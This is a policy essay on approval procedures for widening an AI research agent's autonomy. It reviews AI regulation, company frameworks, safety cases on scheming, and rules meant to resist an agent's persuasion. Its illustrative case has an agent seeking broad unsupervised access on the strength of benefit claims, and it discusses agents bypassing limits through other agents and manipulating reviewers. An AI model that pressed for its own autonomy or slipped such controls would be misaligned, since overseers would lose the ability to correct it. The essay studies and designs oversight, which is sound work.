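Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

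That awareness is useful but probably won't be enough. Most testers in the coding experiment described earlier approved a clearly dangerous command, even though the prompt was meant to let them refuse. The Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, normally requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

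Under the Act's original schedule, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A research agent that only plans chemistry experiments probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.

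General-purpose models come under separate rules, which developers can comply with by following a voluntary code. The code includes harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, and mentions influence on people who make high-stakes decisions. Those people could include overseers, but the code doesn't specify when a company should give an agent more autonomy.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it was not creating a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump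 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

These American measures focus on release, but by then a developer may have used a model internally for months. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold boost from internal models. A government test just before release would come too late to affect how much autonomy such models had during that internal use.

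Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover an unreleased model if the company decides that the model poses significant additional risks, or if the company uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic estimated that Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured work in August. A model that leads a quarter of the research might therefore not be covered automatically, though Anthropic could still include it.

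California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes further than most laws in covering AI models that developers use internally. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from these models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight, and to send the state summaries of their risk assessments. This gives the government more information about internal use, but companies still decide how much autonomy to grant.

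### Judging the arrangements by four questions

The table compares these arrangements as ways to decide on autonomy, although their authors wrote some of them for other purposes.

| Arrangement | Criteria fixed beforehand? | Decider independent of the benefit? | Evidence gathered without relying on the AI? | Does permission expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Partly: it has thresholds but can rewrite them | No, but independent trustees can request a review | Partly: outsiders have checked some claims, while Claude grades its own role | No: regular risk reports, but no automatic end |
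| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Partly: leaders can adjust requirements | No, but the board can overrule them | Partly: testing includes expert judgement | No automatic end |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Partly: it has critical levels but can revise them | No: internal councils review the response | Partly: some tests involve outsiders | No automatic end |
| EU Article 14 | For oversight features, but not for widening autonomy | Not necessarily: the user's organisation appoints the overseer | Not guaranteed | No, but a person must be able to stop the system |
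| US voluntary framework | Little public information | Yes, financially, though officials may want the benefits | Possibly: officials can test the model themselves | Unclear, but officials have forced a withdrawal |

The US government is the closest to an independent decision-maker, because its officials don't earn more when a company releases a model. But they may worry about falling behind China, and outsiders can't judge how they decide. The Information reported in 2026 that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. The company frameworks are easier to inspect, but they leave the main decision to people who work for the developer and may own its shares.

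Fixed criteria can also be hard to apply. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some changes were sensible, such as clarifying what it means to double AI progress, and a company that never corrected a bad threshold would be no safer. But a company can learn how close a model is to a threshold before deciding whether to revise that threshold, so an outsider can't easily tell a correction from a convenient change.

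The lack of expiry dates may matter most once an agent is already working. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so staff regularly have to explain why they think the risk is acceptable. But if nobody acts on a worrying report, the agents keep working. The same kind of default led people to invest more in Brockner and colleagues' experiment.

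## Designing approval decisions that resist persuasion

The laboratory can write its own procedure for deciding how much its research agent may do alone, without waiting for developers or governments to improve their frameworks. It can design each rule to prevent a mistake that other decision-makers have made. A developer could use the same rules for its own models, though some would be a much greater burden for it than for the laboratory.

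### Writing the rules before anyone asks

An approval rule is a condition that a request must meet before an overseer grants more autonomy. The laboratory needs to set its approval rules before the agent asks for anything, because a board that has just heard that a treatment could arrive a year early would probably write rules that let the request through.

It also matters who writes the rules. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, stopping rules helped executives drop failing products when the rules were given to them, but did little when executives set their own. So the project lead shouldn't write the rules for the project's agent. The laboratory's safety officer could draft them and the board could adopt them. Any later change would apply only to requests made at least three months afterwards, so nobody could rewrite a rule to suit a pending request.

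The rules also have to decide actual cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of this overreach. People who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data blocked about 40%.

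The rule-writers put off the decision in 81% of their rules by choosing "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. Their few "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Yan recruited some participants only for the rule-writing group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Still, a laboratory rule such as "ask the head of research about large purchases" has the same weakness, and "no purchasing account without an outside review" is harder to get around through persuasion.

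### Judging safety before hearing the benefits

People who hear about a technology's benefits tend to think it is safer, even if they learn nothing new about its risks. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, asked 1,552 people to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text. Among people who read that the benefits were high, risk ratings fell by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. The shift is modest, and the participants had no decision to make, but even a small change in perceived risk can change the outcome of a borderline request.

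The laboratory can guard against this by splitting each request into two files. The safety file covers what the agent would be allowed to do, for how long and within what limits, and the benefits file contains the promised year. Safety reviewers from outside the project read only the safety file and decide whether the request meets the approval rules. If it doesn't, the laboratory refuses it and nobody opens the benefits file. If it does, other people use the threshold calculation to decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

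A promise of ten years then has no more effect on the decision than a promise of three weeks. The reviewers may guess at the benefits, since everyone in the building knows the project is about a treatment, but they aren't shown a figure and can't cite one in their decision. If agents in general prove more useful than the board expected, the board can accept more risk, but the change must apply to all future requests and take effect after three months' notice.

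### Setting tiers by the worst plausible loss

One standard for every request would be either too strict for a night of routine experiments or too lax for control of purchasing. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that the threshold for authorising an action should never fall as the possible harm grows. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero say people should also consider whether they can undo a task's effects and how easily they can check its result. For instance, they can delete a draft email but can't take back one the agent has sent.

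To place a request in a tier, the safety reviewers add up the damage the agent could do if it misused everything it can reach. They don't start by asking how likely this is, because past good behaviour is weak evidence about rare disasters. An agent with about a 5% risk of causing a disaster each night would still have a 5% chance of working for 60 nights without one, and its chance of causing one in the next 60 nights would be 95%. To be 95% confident that the risk over 60 nights is below 1%, the laboratory would need about 17,900 nights without a disaster, or 49 years.

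Locks, spending caps and separate networks work much sooner, because they limit the loss no matter how the agent behaves. The figures in these tiers are illustrative.

| Tier | Worst plausible loss | Evidence required | Who must agree | Longest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $25,000, repairable within a week | Independent tests of the limits, and 200 supervised tasks without a serious error | Safety officer; the outside reviewer can refuse | 60 nights |
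| 2 | Up to $250,000, repairable within ten weeks | Also, tests by an outside team using its own methods | Safety officer and outside reviewer | 30 nights |
| 3 | Anything larger, any injury, any leak of patient records, or anything nobody can undo | Also, a full safety case and an outside review of it | Safety officer, outside reviewer and board | 7 nights |

A model doesn't move up an autonomy tier just because it is more capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes this distinction by defining five levels of allowed autonomy, from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real uses will stay within the first three.

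### Using evidence the agent didn't write

The agent may argue for its own request, but the laboratory should treat the argument as a list of claims to check. It could limit the list to five claims, since an AI can produce figures faster than anyone can check them. It could also strike out any claim that nobody has checked.

Claims that pass a check can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can change how a reviewer interprets it. A staff member should therefore rewrite the claims that pass the check. For example, "200 experiments without an error" might become "staff noticed no errors in 200 experiments, seven of which gave the agent access to anything valuable".

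Reviewers should also write down their own estimate of the risk before they see anyone else's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends a similar step for AI models that grade other models' answers, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends it for people who review a developer's work.

The best evidence on how to choose testers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For half of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements on surprise visits, and in the second year accuracy affected the auditors' pay.

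Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new one made such reports 80% less likely, and the plants cut their pollution. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors under both arrangements, so the auditors' character can't explain it. Duflo and her colleagues tested the four changes together, so their results don't show which mattered most.

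The laboratory could copy all four measures. Neither the project lead nor the vendor would pick the tester, who would receive a flat fee from a central budget. Someone else would repeat a fifth of the tests, and the tester's accuracy would affect their future pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests further protections for reviews of AI companies, including public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited.

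The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between confirming a developer's own assessment and testing its claims by different methods. The laboratory needs some testing by different methods, because repeating a flawed test will usually give the same wrong result.

### Safety cases for the highest tier

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it.

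Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that the model would need both awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and that it lacked at least one. Six outside reviewers then each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case.

Reviewers found a gap in the theory behind DeepMind's safety case, which overlooked serious harm that doesn't require stealth. In 2012, for example, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. All it took was access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model would lack abilities such as stealth in real use, and said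 that the case should explain what would make it invalid. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision.

High confidence in a whole safety case is also hard to reach. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined a fragment of one with just seven parts. If the parts are independent and the argument needs all of them, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). According to *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, experts disagree on how much safety cases will improve safety, and comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. For now, overseers will therefore have to refuse most tier 3 requests.

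### Making permission run out

Every grant should end on a set date unless someone renews it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes permissions with expiry dates and limits on how many times one agent can pass its authority to another. The research agent's limit could be zero, so it couldn't bypass its restrictions by instructing the ordering agent.

A grant of autonomy should end early if its basis changes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should stay justified by current evidence and conditions. Replacing the agent's underlying model, for instance, would end the grant. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) sets out four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that work independently within auditable limits, and recommends that progress depend on demonstrated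 reliability.

The people who first granted the AI autonomy shouldn't decide whether to renew it. Tantri (2025), in *The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis*, studied Indian state banks that must replace their chief executives at 60, so the timing of a change didn't depend on performance. During the global financial crisis, banks with a new chief executive were 28.9% less likely to lend to weak borrowers in a given quarter.

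Tantri attributes this to career incentives. An old chief executive could hide bad loans until retirement, while a new one would still be in charge when the loans failed. The difference between them disappeared in normal times and at banks too short of capital to admit losses. A newcomer at the laboratory may therefore help only if she will still be there when problems emerge and can bear the consequences of reporting them. Someone on a three-month rotation might be as tempted to put off reporting bad news as her predecessor was.

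Some evidence also supports keeping the original decision-maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first decision as buying an option to continue later. Those who had made it then took bad news more seriously and were less likely to escalate than newcomers. The laboratory can use both findings by treating each grant as an option, listing in advance the events that would end it, and letting the first decision-maker give evidence but not vote at renewal.

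An approval should take effect only after seven days, during which the outside reviewer can refuse it without anyone's agreement. The delay also reduces the pressure to decide quickly. In a 2000 study that Efendic and colleagues partly repeated, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues found that time pressure strengthened people's tendency to see beneficial technologies as low in risk.

Finally, the laboratory should practise withdrawing the agent's autonomy. Once during each grant, the safety officer should restore the sign-off requirement for three days without warning. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests measuring how long people take to respond when an agent hands over work, and how long they then take to gain competent control. If staff can't take competent control within a working day, the laboratory has become too dependent on the agent and should suspend the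 grant until they can.

### How much support each rule has

No study has tested these rules, together or one at a time, on people deciding whether to widen an agent's autonomy. The table labels evidence "direct" if it comes from people approving an AI agent's actions and "analogy" if it comes from other kinds of decisions.

| Rule | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rules fixed in advance by someone else | Standards that bend to suit a request | Direct, but only as a warning about "ask me" rules; analogy for the rest |
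| Safety before benefits | Phantom fixation | Analogy: ratings of other technologies |
| Independent evidence | Trusting the party under review | Analogy: pollution audits |
| Tiers by worst plausible loss | One standard for trivial and ruinous requests | Untested, though other industries do something similar |
| Renewal by new people | Escalation of commitment | Analogy: banks and experiments, with one contrary result |
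| Waiting period | Urgency | Analogy: experiments on time pressure |
| Expiry date | Continuing by default | Analogy: one experiment on investing |
| Practice withdrawals | Dependence on the agent | Untested |
| Outside reviewer who can refuse | Authority concentrated in one person | Analogy: case studies such as Heartland |

### One request, refused and then approved

The figures in this example are also illustrative. In early March the agent asks to work overnight without sign-off. It requests access to the whole reagent store, a purchasing account and control of the ordering agent, and promises that the treatment will arrive a year sooner.

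The safety reviewers never see that promise. They calculate that the agent could ruin $40,000 of reagents, spend $150,000 before anyone reads the monthly statement, and corrupt ten weeks of results that cost $20,000 a week to produce. These losses total $390,000, and a bad mixture could also injure the morning staff. The possible injury puts the request in tier 3, and nobody has written a safety case, so the laboratory refuses the request within a week. In its reply, the laboratory lists the kinds of access that caused the problem and doesn't mention the treatment.

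In early May the project team comes back with a narrower request.

| | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Any | 40 on a fixed list |
| Reagents within reach | The whole store | A locked cabinet worth $6,000 |
| Purchasing | An account and the ordering agent | None |
| Logs | Kept by the agent's own software | Copied to a machine the agent can't alter |
| Worst plausible loss | $390,000 and an injury | $20,000 |
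| Tier | 3 | 1 |

The $20,000 covers the reagents, $9,000 of damage to equipment and $5,000 of spoiled samples. An engineer from another department tests the limits by sending 100 forbidden commands through the agent's account. Two get through because the robots still accept an old command format. After the laboratory fixes this, the system blocks the original 100 commands and 100 new ones.

The agent completed 200 supervised experiments without an error, which suggests that its ordinary error rate is below 1.5%. If it runs six experiments a night for 60 nights, the laboratory should expect at most about five errors, which it can afford at $400 each.

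No one opens the benefits file until this point. A planner from outside the project then finds that most of the wait is for clinical trials, and that 60 nights of work would save about two weeks. The possible loss of $20,000 equals one week's work, so the grant is worthwhile if the chance that the agent will behave is above 1/(2 + 1), or about 33%. With March's possible loss of 19.5 weeks, the same saving would have required a chance of about 91%, even without counting the injury.

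The safety officer approves the request. During the seven-day wait, the outside reviewer notices that two of the experiments send incompatible chemicals into the same waste line and refuses to accept the grant until the team removes both experiments. The agent starts work in late May with 38 experiments.

During the practice withdrawal in June, staff need two days to take over one instrument because the only person who knew how to run it has left. The safety officer suspends the night runs until two other people have learned to run it. When the grant expires, a new panel finds that the agent has saved nine days instead of two weeks, with four minor errors. The panel renews the grant on the same terms and turns down a new request for a purchasing account, which would need a tier 2 review.

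### Objections to restrictive approval

Delaying approval can lead to deaths. Suppose the March promise was true, and full autonomy would have cut a five-year project to four years. Granting autonomy twelve weeks later would delay the treatment by about two and a half weeks, because the project continues at its normal speed in the meantime. If 1,000 people a year fall ill and the treatment would cure 45 more in every 100, about 21 people would miss a cure because of that delay, compared with about 450 if the laboratory never granted full autonomy.

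Deciding small requests quickly reduces this drawback, as does explaining in refusals what would change the answer. But the procedure will sometimes turn down a request that simply weighing benefits against risks would have favoured, because safety reviewers can't take large benefits into account. The procedure is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm across all requests than it causes, and nobody has measured either amount.

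Rivals may also refuse to wait. A developer can still follow most of the rules, since splitting a request into two files or setting an expiry date takes only hours. A claim that a rival is about to win belongs in the benefits file with the other claims, and someone should check it. An outside review takes more work. The DeepMind review took about four person-months and left open whether a faster one was possible. By the time a review that long ended, a developer might have moved on to its next model. A single developer in a close race has no adequate answer to this problem. The outside reviewer's power to refuse would have to bind the developer's competitors too, through law or a verifiable agreement.

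An honest agent faces restrictions meant for a dishonest one. If 95 of 100 agents are honest, 95% of the restrictions fall on agents that don't need them. Banks already treat honest employees this way when they require two signatures. An agent's tier depends on what it can access, so refusing its request doesn't imply that it is dishonest. An honest agent can also get a faster decision by proposing tight limits and making its claims easy to check. These points justify the restrictions well enough if lost work is the only harm. The justification would be much weaker if the restrictions harmed interests that AI systems had, and there is no agreed way to weigh that possibility.

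Reviewers could also start approving everything out of fatigue. Perplexity and Anthropic both call approval fatigue a core weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

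*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewing more requests can weaken oversight. Suppose ten of 300 requests are bad, and a filter flags 30, including eight of the bad ones. A fresh reviewer who reads only the flagged requests and catches 90% of the bad ones stops about seven, while a tired reviewer who reads all 300 and catches 20% stops two.

The laboratory's reviewers would see only a few requests a year, each for a whole grant. The laboratory can also test them with planted bad requests that never take effect. If a reviewer catches ten out of ten, the laboratory can be 95% confident that she would catch at least 74% of similar ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight needs, and recommends rotating overseers and preserving their expertise. The practice withdrawals help preserve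 those skills. Together these measures answer the objection fairly well, although planted requests test only for faults that somebody thought of.

The hardest objection is that a very capable system will know things its reviewers can't check. One response is to have someone argue against the system. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate. When a single expert argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change that could easily be chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which judges relying on a single human adviser often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agent arguing unopposed for its own autonomy is in the same position as that adviser, so the laboratory should pay someone, or set up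 a second model, to argue the other side.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes also using a second model to monitor the conversation and privately warn the person when it detects signs of manipulation. Judges who are right 58% of the time are still wrong about two times in five. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four worked less often as the system under oversight grew stronger.

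The tiers avoid part of the problem, because a locked cabinet stays locked however clever the agent is. But people decide what the worst plausible loss is, and they can only count the harms they think of. A far more capable system might do damage using only its 38 approved experiments, for example by producing results that lead staff to do something dangerous. No rule in the procedure deals with this adequately. Even under full supervision, the laboratory's staff would be acting on results they couldn't check, and not using the system at all would mean giving up the one with the most to offer.
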